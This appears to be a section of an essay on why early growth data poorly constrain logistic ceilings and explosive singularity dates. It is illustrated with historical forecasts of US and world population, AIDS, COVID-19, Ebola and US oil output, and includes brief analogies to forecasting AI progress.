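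Chance also limits forecasts when numbers are small. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that are bound to die out, with every rate known exactly. The standard deviation of the final size exceeds its average unless people recover at least 2.4 times as fast as they infect others. If each case causes half a new case on average, outbreaks average two cases in total, with a standard deviation of about two and a half. AI progress may have some of this randomness if it depends on a few large discoveries.

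### What forecasters can do, and what it costs

The best remedy is information from outside the curve. A disease can't infect more people than there are, so an epidemiologist starts with an upper limit on K that doesn't depend on the case counts. Knowing the latest likely date for the turning point can also help. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak didn't converge until slightly after the turning point. But mosquitoes become scarce there from May, so the researchers could set a rough latest date for the turning point, which improved the earlier estimates.

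Knowing the growth rate helps less in estimating the ceiling than it may seem to. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the last taken at 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they estimated the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. But they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so using it as the estimate would have given the exact ceiling without any data.

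A forecast that uses outside information also inherits its errors. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, improved their fit for each country by using data from the others, and estimated a final US total of about 1.76 million cases. The United States went on to record more than 100 million. Another proposed rule is that logistic forecasts become reliable once the process has passed a third of its ceiling, but this is of little use when the ceiling is unknown.

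A second remedy is to hold out some readings, fit each model to the rest, and see which model best predicts the held-out ones. These should be the most recent readings, because a reading from the middle has neighbours on both sides and almost any fitted curve will pass near it. The forecaster then has to do without the most valuable data until the test is over and all the models can be refitted. Faranda and colleagues found that dropping the latest days changed their forecasts far more than dropping the earliest.

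A held-out test also checks a model only over the period it covers. Suppose the true ceiling is 100, and a forecaster with data up to the "5" row of the first table tests some models on the "10" row. A logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 misses by 8%, which noise could easily explain, so it passes. This shows that the model can predict one doubling ahead, but not that it is right about a ceiling several doublings away.

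Averaging over several models avoids relying on a single one, but it works badly when one of them explodes. If the three curves in the first table get equal weight, their average at the "10" row is 10.0, which is sensible. At the "100" row it is 3,380, which is far from every model's value, and one row later it is infinite. Even a 1% weight on the explosive curve would make that average infinite. It is better to report the probability of each outcome separately, as weather forecasters do with rain. Choosing the weights is still a problem, because the early data can't distinguish between models that fit them equally well. The weights then come mostly from the forecaster's prior opinion.

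The last remedy is to forecast only a short way ahead. A prediction can be accurate even when the parameters behind it are not, so Simpson and Maclaren carry the uncertainty in every parameter through to the predicted curve and judge the prediction itself. A forecaster with data up to the point where the exponential reaches 10 can say something useful about the next doubling but very little about the third. In the first table, the highest curve is 1.2 times the lowest at that point. The ratio rises to 1.5 after one doubling, 2.9 when the exponential reaches 50, and about 200 when it reaches 100.

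That horizon is measured in doublings, so its length in calendar time depends on how fast capability grows. A forecast that is good for one doubling gives a government a year's notice if capability doubles every year, but only four months' notice if it doubles every four months.

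## Human population: a logistic and an explosive forecast of the same curve

Forecasters have fitted both kinds of curve to human population, and their forecasts can now be checked. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic to the population of the United States and found a ceiling of 197 million. The country now has about 340 million people, so the logistic forecast was far too low. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to the population of the world and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has just passed and the world has about 8.3 billion people, so the explosive forecast was far too high.

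### A ceiling of 197 million

Pearl was a biologist and Reed a biostatistician, both at Johns Hopkins University, and they arrived at the logistic without knowing of Verhulst's work. In their paper, which Smith and Keyfitz (2013) reprint in *Mathematical Demography*, they treated the country as a limited area and forced the curve through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. With N in millions and t in years since 1780, it is

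N = 197.27/(1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313t))

The equation has only three adjustable numbers, yet its curve passes close to all thirteen censuses of the period. The typical error is 0.46 million people, and the largest error, in 1860, is about a million in a population of 31 million.

The forecasts were close at first. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared them with the next three censuses and found errors of 1.6%, 0.3% and 3.7%. They also refitted the curve to all the censuses up to 1940. The table compares the original and refitted curves with the counts, in millions. The counts from 1950 onwards are from *U.S. Population Data*.

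| Census | 1920 curve | 1940 refit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The original curve was still less than 2% off in 1950. Then the baby boom, and later a rise in immigration, pushed the population above it. The US population passed the predicted ceiling around 1967 and reached 309 million by 2010, according to Illustrative Mathematics' *Logistic Growth Model, Explicit Version*. Pearl and Reed had also dated the inflection point, after which growth should have slowed, to April 1914, but the largest gain of any decade in the twentieth century came in the 1990s.

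Sandberg and colleagues saw two errors in their simulations, an inflection point placed near the present and a ceiling at about twice the current level.

The forecast failed because the population was not following a logistic, even though the censuses identified the ceiling of the fitted logistic fairly well. Raising or lowering the 1850 count by 3% moves that ceiling only to 179 or 223 million. Debecker and Modis suggest a 20% margin for a curve near its midpoint, which would have given a range of 158 to 237 million, but the country passed 237 million in the mid-1980s.

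Pearl and Reed did look for evidence outside the curve. They calculated that 197 million Americans would need about 260 trillion calories a year, while American farms had been producing about 137 trillion. The country would have to import nearly half its food, and they doubted that other countries could spare that much. This seemed to confirm the ceiling independently. They allowed that a radical increase in farm output would change the answer. They thought American agriculture had already reached diminishing returns, but its corn yields have since risen more than sixfold.

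The 1940 refit lowered the ceiling to 184 million, because the Depression had held down births in the 1930s and a logistic curve can represent such a slump only as the population nearing its ceiling. The new curve fit the sixteen censuses up to 1940 better than the old one, with a typical error of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million, but it missed the 1950 count by 5%, nearly three times the old curve's error.

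Pearl and colleagues had always said that a population would stay on its logistic only if the conditions of growth did not seriously change, and that they would fit a new curve if they did. That condition is fair, but it protects the logistic from almost any evidence, because a census that disagrees with the curve can count only against the latest constants. Those constants can change a lot. A logistic fitted to the censuses up to 2000 in *U.S. Population Data* has a ceiling of 443 million and gives a 1790 population nearly twice the actual one.

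### Feller's objection

In *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940), the mathematician William Feller questioned whether such fits were evidence for the logistic. According to *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011), Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment, chose several S-shaped functions at random and ranked them by how well they fitted, and the logistic came last. He concluded that the logistic's agreement with observed growth added nothing significant to whatever plausibility it had from its derivation.

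Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz curve to fit more widely than any other S-curve with three constants. The choice of curve affects the forecast, since the alternatives that Verhulst tried in 1838 gave "very different values for the upper limit".

The American censuses show how different those values can be. The next table shows two other S-curves, the theta-logistic with θ = 0.5 and the Gompertz, that pass through the same three counts Pearl and Reed used. Figures are in millions.

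| Curve | Typical error, 1790–1910 | Ceiling | Forecast for 1940 | Forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.46 | 197 | 136 | 185 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 416 | 150 | 274 |
| Gompertz | 1.1 | about 10,900 | 162 | 416 |
| Census count | | | 131 | 281 |

The logistic fits these data best, so Feller's ranking doesn't hold for them. But all three curves stay within 5% of every census up to 1910, even though their ceilings range from 197 million to almost 11 billion, which exceeds the current world population.

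A forecaster who compared the curves in 1940 would have kept the logistic, which was then 4% too high, and rejected the θ = 0.5 curve, which was 14% too high. By 2000 the rejected curve was within 3% of the count and the logistic was 34% too low. The θ = 0.5 curve's later accuracy was partly luck, since the censuses up to 1910 gave no sign of a baby boom. Even so, thirty years of accurate forecasts can lead a forecaster to choose a model with the wrong ceiling.

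The logistic curve fit US population growth well even while its assumptions were false. It assumes a limited area, but US territory more than tripled between 1790 and 1853, and immigrants kept arriving. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* cites American growth as a case where the curve fits although its assumptions fail, and attributes the curve's undeserved reputation as a universal law to such cases.

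### Infinity on a Friday

The statistician Udny Yule pointed out in 1925 that a population isn't following a simple logistic if its percentage growth rate keeps rising, apart from disturbances (reprinted in Shulman 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). The US population passed this test, since its growth fell from 35% in the 1790s to 21% in the 1900s, but world population failed it because its percentage growth rate had been rising for centuries.

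Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, proposed an explanation. Animals that can't communicate mostly compete, so each does worse as their numbers rise. People can cooperate, and a larger population may therefore be better at overcoming whatever nature puts in its way. So they let the percentage growth rate rise with population:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

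This is the returns-exponent equation with r = 1 + 1/k. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The fitted k of 0.99 makes r almost exactly 2, the ordinary hyperbola. The denominator reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on 13 November. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%, and the calculated error on the date was only five and a half years.

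The date also seemed stable. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their time. But the early data are largely guesswork. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, around half of what historians now usually estimate. It also gives a population of one person some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

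The paper was partly a joke, and it said that our descendants would be squeezed to death before they could starve. But its formula was a serious fit, and it forecast population well for decades. The table compares its forecasts with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
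| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2026 (start of year) | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday, world population was still ahead of the formula's forecast. The forecast was 12% too high for 2000 and more than three times the actual population for 2020.

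### Births, not food

World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. After the Second World War, vaccines, antibiotics, cleaner water and better food supplies cut death rates quickly in poorer countries. Birth rates stayed high for a while, so growth sped up. Birth rates then fell too, from an average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to between two and two and a half now.

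The crowding and depletion in the logistic equation don't describe how human population growth slowed. Death rates kept falling and the food supply per person grew, the opposite of what a food shortage should have caused. Birth rates are lowest in many of the richest countries, where people could most easily afford more children. Couples wanted smaller families as more of their children survived, more girls went to school and more people moved to cities. Contraception made smaller families easier to have, and some governments, most forcefully China's, pushed for them.

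A survey of farmland and minerals in 1960 would therefore have missed the limit that mattered. Von Foerster and his colleagues came closer than most to identifying it. They argued that people could limit population growth before natural constraints did, and that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, mostly through private decisions and without the worldwide control mechanism they had in mind.

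### Why the hyperbola fitted for so long

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990". Kremer argues that more people have more ideas, so technology A improves at a percentage rate proportional to population N. He also argues that, for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than making people richer.

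Suppose total output is AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Output per person is then AN^(α−1). If population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence, N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so N grows at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of A. With α = 0.5, for instance, technology that improves by 1% a year supports population growth of about 2% a year. Because the growth rate of A is proportional to N, the growth rate of N is too. This makes dN/dt proportional to N², so N follows a hyperbola.

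Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived around 1500. They had. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, but the evidence could have contradicted the prediction.

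In Kremer's account, the feedback loop broke when higher output stopped producing more people and began to make people richer. People still had ideas, and those ideas still raised output. AI could restore the broken link, but we can't tell whether it will from two thousand years of population figures.

### Later dates for the singularity

Explosive models continued to appear after the 1960s. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's 2001 paper "Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices" put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, but interpreted the peak as the rounding-off that any real system shows near a singularity, and as a sign that the world had entered a transition to something new. This may be right, but it makes the model hard to test, because a slowdown then supports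 it as much as an acceleration would.

They also showed that population, capital and technology can accelerate together when none would accelerate alone. Davidson and colleagues later found something similar for software and chips.

The population record can also be fitted without a singularity. *Footprints to singularity* fits a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially because death rates decline. The curve is within 10% of every population figure from 1700 to 1987 and stays finite at every date. For 2026 it gives about 13 billion people, which is more than 50% too high, whereas the hyperbola becomes infinite around then. The paper rejects the hyperbola, which also fits, because it "lacks a physical rationale", though Kremer's model supplies an economic one.

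A single logistic doesn't fit the whole curve either. In a logistic, the percentage growth rate falls along a straight line as population rises, but *Global population* finds one straight line before about 1970 and a different one after. It also mentions a rival approach that uses a sequence of logistics with 36 pairs of coefficients, but a good fit is weak evidence for a model with that many coefficients.

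David Roodman's 2020 paper "Modeling the Human Trajectory" applied the explosive model to world output instead of population, because output had kept growing faster. Roodman used estimates going back to 10,000 BC and added random shocks to the growth equation. His model gives a range of possible dates for the singularity, with a median of 2047. This is an improvement on von Foerster's single date, because wars, plagues and lucky inventions can shift when the singularity occurs.

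Roodman's model fits recent data poorly. World output grew by around 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, while the model predicts faster growth as output rises. The model's random shocks are independent of one another, and half a century of slower growth doesn't look like the result of independent shocks. Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the process behind economic history is unstable, and doesn't expect output to become infinite. This claim is easier to defend than a predicted date for the singularity, but much harder to check.

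### The growth rate turned first

Pearl and Reed's curve stayed within 4% of the American census counts until 1950, while the population rose by about two thirds. The doomsday formula stayed within about 12% of the world total until 2000, while the population doubled. Neither forecast stayed accurate much beyond one doubling, roughly as the algebra of early growth would lead us to expect.

In both cases the forecast's error appeared in the growth rate before it appeared in the total. On Pearl and Reed's logistic, American population growth should have slowed from 11% in the 1930s to 9% in the 1940s. Instead it rose from 7% to 15%, and then to 18% in the 1950s. In 1950 the total was still within 2% of the forecast, but the growth rate had risen, which never happens on a logistic. World population growth fell below the doomsday formula's rate in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the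 total fell below the formula's.

A change in the growth rate still needs an explanation. American growth slowed sharply in the 1930s, and Pearl and colleagues lowered their ceiling just before the baby boom. World growth slowed in the 1970s and never recovered. The two slowdowns would have looked much alike on a graph at the time. Demographers could tell more by asking why people were having fewer children. Couples who postpone children during a depression may have them later, but couples who want only two probably won't have more.

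A fitted ceiling is best read as the level where growth would stop if present conditions continued and the chosen S-curve were right. Pearl and Reed's ceiling depended on the farms and family sizes of their day, and both changed. The date when an explosive curve reaches infinity is an upper limit on how long the acceleration can last, but it may be a very loose one. Population growth stopped accelerating about sixty years before the predicted doomsday, when there were only 3.3 billion people.

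## Epidemics and oil: predicting the peak on the way up

Epidemic forecasts can be checked sooner than population forecasts. Pearl and Reed's logistic for population took about forty years to fail, while some forecasts of COVID-19 deaths failed within a month. Epidemic forecasters usually want to know when new cases will peak, and oil forecasters want to know when yearly output will peak. The peak is the inflection point of the running total, so anyone who predicts it with a symmetrical curve also predicts that the final total will be twice the total at the peak.

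### A bell curve for AIDS

In 1990 the epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir predicted that AIDS would soon dwindle in the United States. They relied on Farr's law, a rule from 1840 that new cases in an epidemic rise and fall along a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve. On such a curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by a constant factor. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) reports that Bregman and Langmuir estimated this factor at 0.8647, using cases from 1982 to 1987.

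The forecast has cases rising by 13.7% in 1988, a ratio of 1.137 to the year before. Each later ratio is the previous one multiplied by 0.8647. This gives 0.983 for 1989, a fall of 1.7%, and 0.850 for 1990, a fall of 15%. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives the yearly projections, which end with 921 cases in 1995 and a total of about 200,000. The table compares them with later counts of adults and adolescents by year of diagnosis, from *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*. The forecasts for 1992 and 1994 follow from the constant factor.

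| Year | Farr's law forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 19,333 (last year of data) | 28,564 |
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1992 | 8,600 | 78,530 |
| 1994 | 2,200 | 71,874 |

AIDS diagnoses peaked in the early 1990s, partly because a broader official definition took effect in 1993. From 1998 they settled at about 40,000 a year, according to *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the end of 2006 the CDC had counted 982,498 diagnoses, nearly five times the predicted total.

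The first row of the table shows one thing that went wrong. Late reports and a revised definition raised the 1987 count by almost half, but the 1982 count by only about a quarter. When the newest figures are the least complete, growth seems to be slowing even if it isn't.

Better counts would not have made the forecast accurate, however. Applied to the updated counts for the same six years, Farr's law gives about 42,000 cases for 1989, which is almost exactly right, but it places the peak in that year and gives a total below 300,000.

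The larger mistake was to assume that the decline would mirror the rise. People with HIV went eight to eleven years on average without symptoms, so most of those who would fall ill in the 1990s already carried the virus but did not yet appear in the case counts. Nishiura notes that a survey in the late 1980s had estimated five times as many infected Americans as the predicted total of AIDS cases. For the forecast to come true, about four fifths of those infected would have had to avoid developing AIDS, at a time when treatments were weak. The journal printed two critical editorials alongside the paper, though three of its reviewers had urged publication.

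Other AIDS forecasters did better. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* (Rothenberg, 1993) first shows how far off a carelessly chosen curve can be. An exponential fitted to cases up to 1984 gives 9.3 million cases by the end of 1992 and a straight line gives 11,068, while the reported number was about 285,000. But five more careful extrapolations from the 1980s, using quadratic, cubic and logistic formulas, put the total through 1991 between 185,000 and 324,000. The reported total was 230,941, or about 272,500 after adjustment for missing cases.

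Epidemiologists later preferred a method called back-calculation, which starts from infections:

AIDS cases in year t = sum over x of (infections in year t − x) × (share of infected people who fall ill after x years)

Infections that have already happened determine most of the next few years' cases, so a forecaster does not have to guess the shape of the curve. The CDC's early projections with this method were too high, and came down as estimates of infections and incubation times improved. The method is little help in forecasting the distant future, when the cases will come from infections that haven't happened yet.

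### Deaths that fell more slowly than they rose

In spring 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published some of the most widely reported forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths. It had a sensible reason to avoid the standard epidemic model. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that models with random mixing were predicting millions of deaths because they left out distancing and other changes in behaviour. IHME instead fitted a curve to deaths, which it considered better reported than cases.

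In that curve, total deaths followed a symmetrical S, so daily deaths rose and fell along a bell, as in Farr's law. The first forecast, in late March, was about 81,000 deaths by early August (range 38,000 to 162,000). In early April the forecast dropped to about 60,000 (range 31,000 to 127,000). Reported deaths passed 60,000 on 29 April. In early May IHME switched to a hybrid model that included an epidemic model, and the forecast jumped to about 134,000. Actual deaths by early August were over 150,000, just inside the March range but well above the April one.

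Daily deaths peaked in mid-April, when about 30,000 people had died, so a symmetrical curve would put the final toll near 60,000. But nothing about how a virus spreads under lockdown makes deaths fall as fast as they rose. Suppose each case causes 2.5 others before a lockdown and 0.9 during it. New cases then multiply by 2.5 in each generation of infections on the way up and shrink by only 10% on the way down, so undoing one generation of growth takes almost nine generations.

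IHME's later record doesn't test the original curve, since its model changed with nearly every release, as *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* points out. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law*, another attempt to forecast with that law, predicted that new cases and deaths would fall significantly worldwide by 10 June 2020. Worldwide new cases roughly doubled over the two months after that date. The study had left out 60% of countries, for lack of data or because their growth ratios were not yet shrinking. A bell curve can't describe an epidemic that is still speeding up, so leaving out such countries favoured an early peak.

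### Herd immunity at 10 to 20%

In the standard epidemic model, infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is 60% if R₀ is 2.5. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the disease. In 2020 Gabriela Gomes and colleagues argued that people differ widely in susceptibility and exposure. The virus reaches the most susceptible and most sociable people first, and those who remain are harder to infect, so infections should start to decline sooner.

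The logic is sound, and its effect can be large. Let v be the variance of susceptibility when its average is 1, and suppose that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for such models. If s is the share of people still uninfected, the reproduction number is then

R = R₀ s^(1+v)

instead of R₀s. With R₀ = 2.5, the threshold is 60% if v = 0, 37% if v = 1 and 17% if v = 4. Everything therefore depends on v.

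*A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) modelled differences in age and social activity and found a herd immunity threshold of about 40%. Gomes and colleagues estimated the variation among people by fitting models to the epidemics then under way, and got thresholds of 10–20%. *COVID-19*, a critique of lockdown policy, later quoted that figure.

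But the curves of 2020 could bend for several reasons, including people staying at home. A fit that underestimates the effect of distancing will overestimate the effect of variation. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, call the effect of this variation "almost impossible to measure or quantify". They also show that, in a model, it is equivalent to making a fixed fraction of the population immune from the start. Estimating v from a case curve is therefore much like estimating a ceiling from one, and just as difficult.

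New York City's second wave contradicted the estimated threshold of 10–20%. Antibody surveys in spring 2020 suggested that about a fifth of the city's people had already caught the virus, yet a large second wave began that autumn, before more contagious variants had spread. The estimate failed partly because people's exposure changes over time. Someone who saw nobody in April might go to a wedding in October. The general claim that variation lowers the threshold still stands, and *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2022) derives formulas for the threshold.

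### 1.4 million Ebola cases, if nothing changed

The best-known overestimate of an epidemic was more a warning than a forecast. In September 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC, used case counts up to late August to model what would happen in Liberia and Sierra Leone without further intervention or changes in behaviour. The model projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. By 25 January the three worst-hit countries (these two and Guinea) had reported 22,092 cases, according to the CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015). The final count was about 28,600.

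The 28,600 figure covers reported cases, so the fair comparison is with 550,000, which was about 25 times too high. People often compare 28,600 with 1.4 million, but that figure includes unreported cases.

The paper called the higher projections very unlikely if promised help arrived, suggested limiting such projections to about three months, and calculated that the epidemic would end if about 70% of patients were isolated, in treatment units or elsewhere. Its short-run accuracy was good. Eleven days after the last data, its estimate for Liberia was 9% too high, and after sixteen days its estimate for Sierra Leone was 7% too low. But cases had not doubled even once in either period, and the January projection required between seven and eight doublings. The two countries' combined population of over ten million was too large to be a useful limit on the projection.

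In *Ebola in West Africa*, the CDC credits the scenario with speeding up the international response. If so, the warning helped prevent the cases it projected, as intended. But the faster response can't explain all of the error, because weekly cases in Liberia peaked between 14 and 20 September, shortly before the scenario appeared (CDC, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, 2014). People had already begun to change how they treated the sick and buried the dead.

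Other modellers made the same mistake. Chretien, Riley and George (2015) found in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* that 18 of the 22 forecasts assuming no new measures were too high. The average percentage error grew by 29% for each extra week of forecast, or nearly eightfold over eight weeks. Forecasts that restrained growth, for instance with a decay term or clustered contacts, had errors about 90% smaller.

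They also found that models fitted to cumulative cases gave ranges for R₀ about 85% narrower than those fitted to weekly cases. A running total looks smooth because each figure contains all the earlier ones, and this smoothness makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

### Growth to the power p

One way to restrain growth is the generalized-growth model of Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*. If C is the total number of cases so far, new cases arrive at the rate

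dC/dt = kC^p

This is the returns-exponent equation with p in place of r. (Viboud and colleagues use the letter r for the constant k.) At p = 1, the total grows exponentially. At p = 0.5, the number of new cases per day rises linearly, and at p = 0 it stays constant. The next table starts with 100 cases growing at 10% a day.

| Day | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 272 | 259 | 232 |
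| 30 | 2,009 | 1,379 | 718 |
| 60 | 40,343 | 10,995 | 2,132 |

The first two columns differ by 5% on day 10 and almost fourfold by day 60, so early data barely distinguish them, as with the returns exponent.

Viboud and colleagues estimated p for about twenty outbreaks. The average was 0.61, but the values varied widely.

| Outbreak | p | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 |
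| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 0.86 | 0.68–1.0 |
| Ebola, Gueckedou (Guinea), 2014 | 0.71 | 0.31–1.0 |
| AIDS, New York City, from 1982 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 0.42 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 0.14 | 0–0.37 |

Textbook theory gives p = 1 for the early phase of all these epidemics. The theory fails because patients mostly meet family and neighbours, who are soon infected or immune, and because people become careful. Influenza, which spreads through the air, comes closest to the theory.

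The estimates have weaknesses. Viboud and colleagues did not allow p to exceed 1, so their method could not have detected explosive growth. They chose the outbreaks for convenience. The range for New York is implausibly narrow because it reflects only chance variation in the counts, not the possibility that the equation is wrong. The exponent also combines every cause of slowing, so it can't separate clustered contacts from changed behaviour.

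Ebola's growth across West Africa as a whole looked exponential at first. In *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) explain that local outbreaks started at different times, and that most grew more slowly than an exponential and levelled off within a few generations of infection. New districts kept having outbreaks as those in earlier districts ended. A series of S-shaped technologies can also add up to an exponential total, and here too the separate curves were not visible in the national data. District data became public only in November 2014, when the worst of the epidemic was over.

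Chowell and colleagues report that models with slower-than-exponential growth substantially improved forecasts of the epidemic's course and size, though they arrived late in the outbreak. The 90% reduction in error that Chretien and colleagues found is consistent with this, but it covers several kinds of restraint and does not test this equation by itself. In the generalized-growth model, new cases keep rising for any p above 0, so forecasting the date of the peak requires adding a ceiling.

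### Oil: the right date and the wrong ceiling

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an oil industry meeting that American crude oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970.

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from a fixed amount of oil. Yearly production begins at zero and must return to zero, and the area under its curve is the total oil ever extracted. By 1956 American wells had produced 52.5 billion barrels. Hubbert adjusted other geologists' surveys to get an eventual total of 150 billion. Output was 2.42 billion barrels a year and still rising, and the decline would be long because old fields empty slowly. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met all these conditions and peaked much later than 1965. Raising the assumed total to 200 billion barrels moved the peak only to about 1970.

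Later writers often call these curves logistic. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives both a growth rate of 6%, which can't be right for the lower one. A logistic with a ceiling of 150 billion barrels and a rate of 6% peaks at 2.25 billion barrels a year, less than the country was already producing. A 6% logistic works well for the higher curve, and the table uses it in place of Hubbert's drawing.

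| Year | Logistic, 200 billion barrels | Actual output (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1970 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1985 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2008 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The success should be discounted somewhat, because Hubbert's own estimate of 150 billion barrels put the peak five years too early. The famous date came from adding 50 billion barrels to allow for better technology, an amount that AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* calls arbitrary.

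The date was also easier to predict than the ceiling. For a logistic fitted to the same early data, raising the ceiling by a third delays the peak by ln(4/3)/k years. With k = 0.06 that is 4.8 years, almost exactly the gap between Hubbert's two dates. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the ceiling and still get the peak nearly right, so the peak's arrival on time in 1970 was weak evidence for a ceiling of 200 billion barrels.

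Output then fell for most of four decades, though more slowly than the logistic curve. From the late 2000s, companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses pressurised fluid to crack rock, and got oil out of shale that ordinary wells could not drain. Production passed its 1970 record in 2018. The United States has now produced well over 200 billion barrels.

Hubbert had stated that the reserve figures assumed the techniques of the time, which recovered only about a third of the oil underground. He expected that if the peak came within ten or fifteen years, better recovery would probably slow the decline rather than change the date of the peak. He was right for the rest of the century. The paper also included a precedent for what came later. Oil production in Illinois had peaked and then declined for about 25 years while geologists could search only from surface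 rocks. Seismic surveys, introduced in 1937, then led to a second and much larger peak in 1940. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois but drew a single peak for the whole country.

The same method did worse on American natural gas and world oil. Hubbert predicted that American gas production would peak around 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year. It first peaked in the early 1970s, but at about 22 trillion, and shale gas later took output far above that. He predicted that world oil production would peak around 2000 at two and a half times its 1956 level. By then it was more than four times the mid-1950s level and still rising.

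Deming regards the theory of peak oil as falsified. That is a fair judgment of the popular version, which holds that a decline in production is permanent, but less fair to the 1956 paper, which made a conditional forecast and got the date right under its conditions.

### Four kinds of error

These forecasts failed in different ways, and some of the errors were easier to catch in advance than others.

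| Kind of error | Where it did most damage | A check that forecasters could have made |
|---|---|---|
| Biased counts | AIDS cases for 1987 | See how much earlier years' counts rose after first publication |
| Wrongly assumed symmetry | AIDS; COVID-19 deaths | Ask what would make the decline as fast as the rise |
| People who reacted | Ebola; herd immunity | Run the model with behaviour that responds to cases |
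| A ceiling that moved | American oil | Ask which resources a new technique could add |

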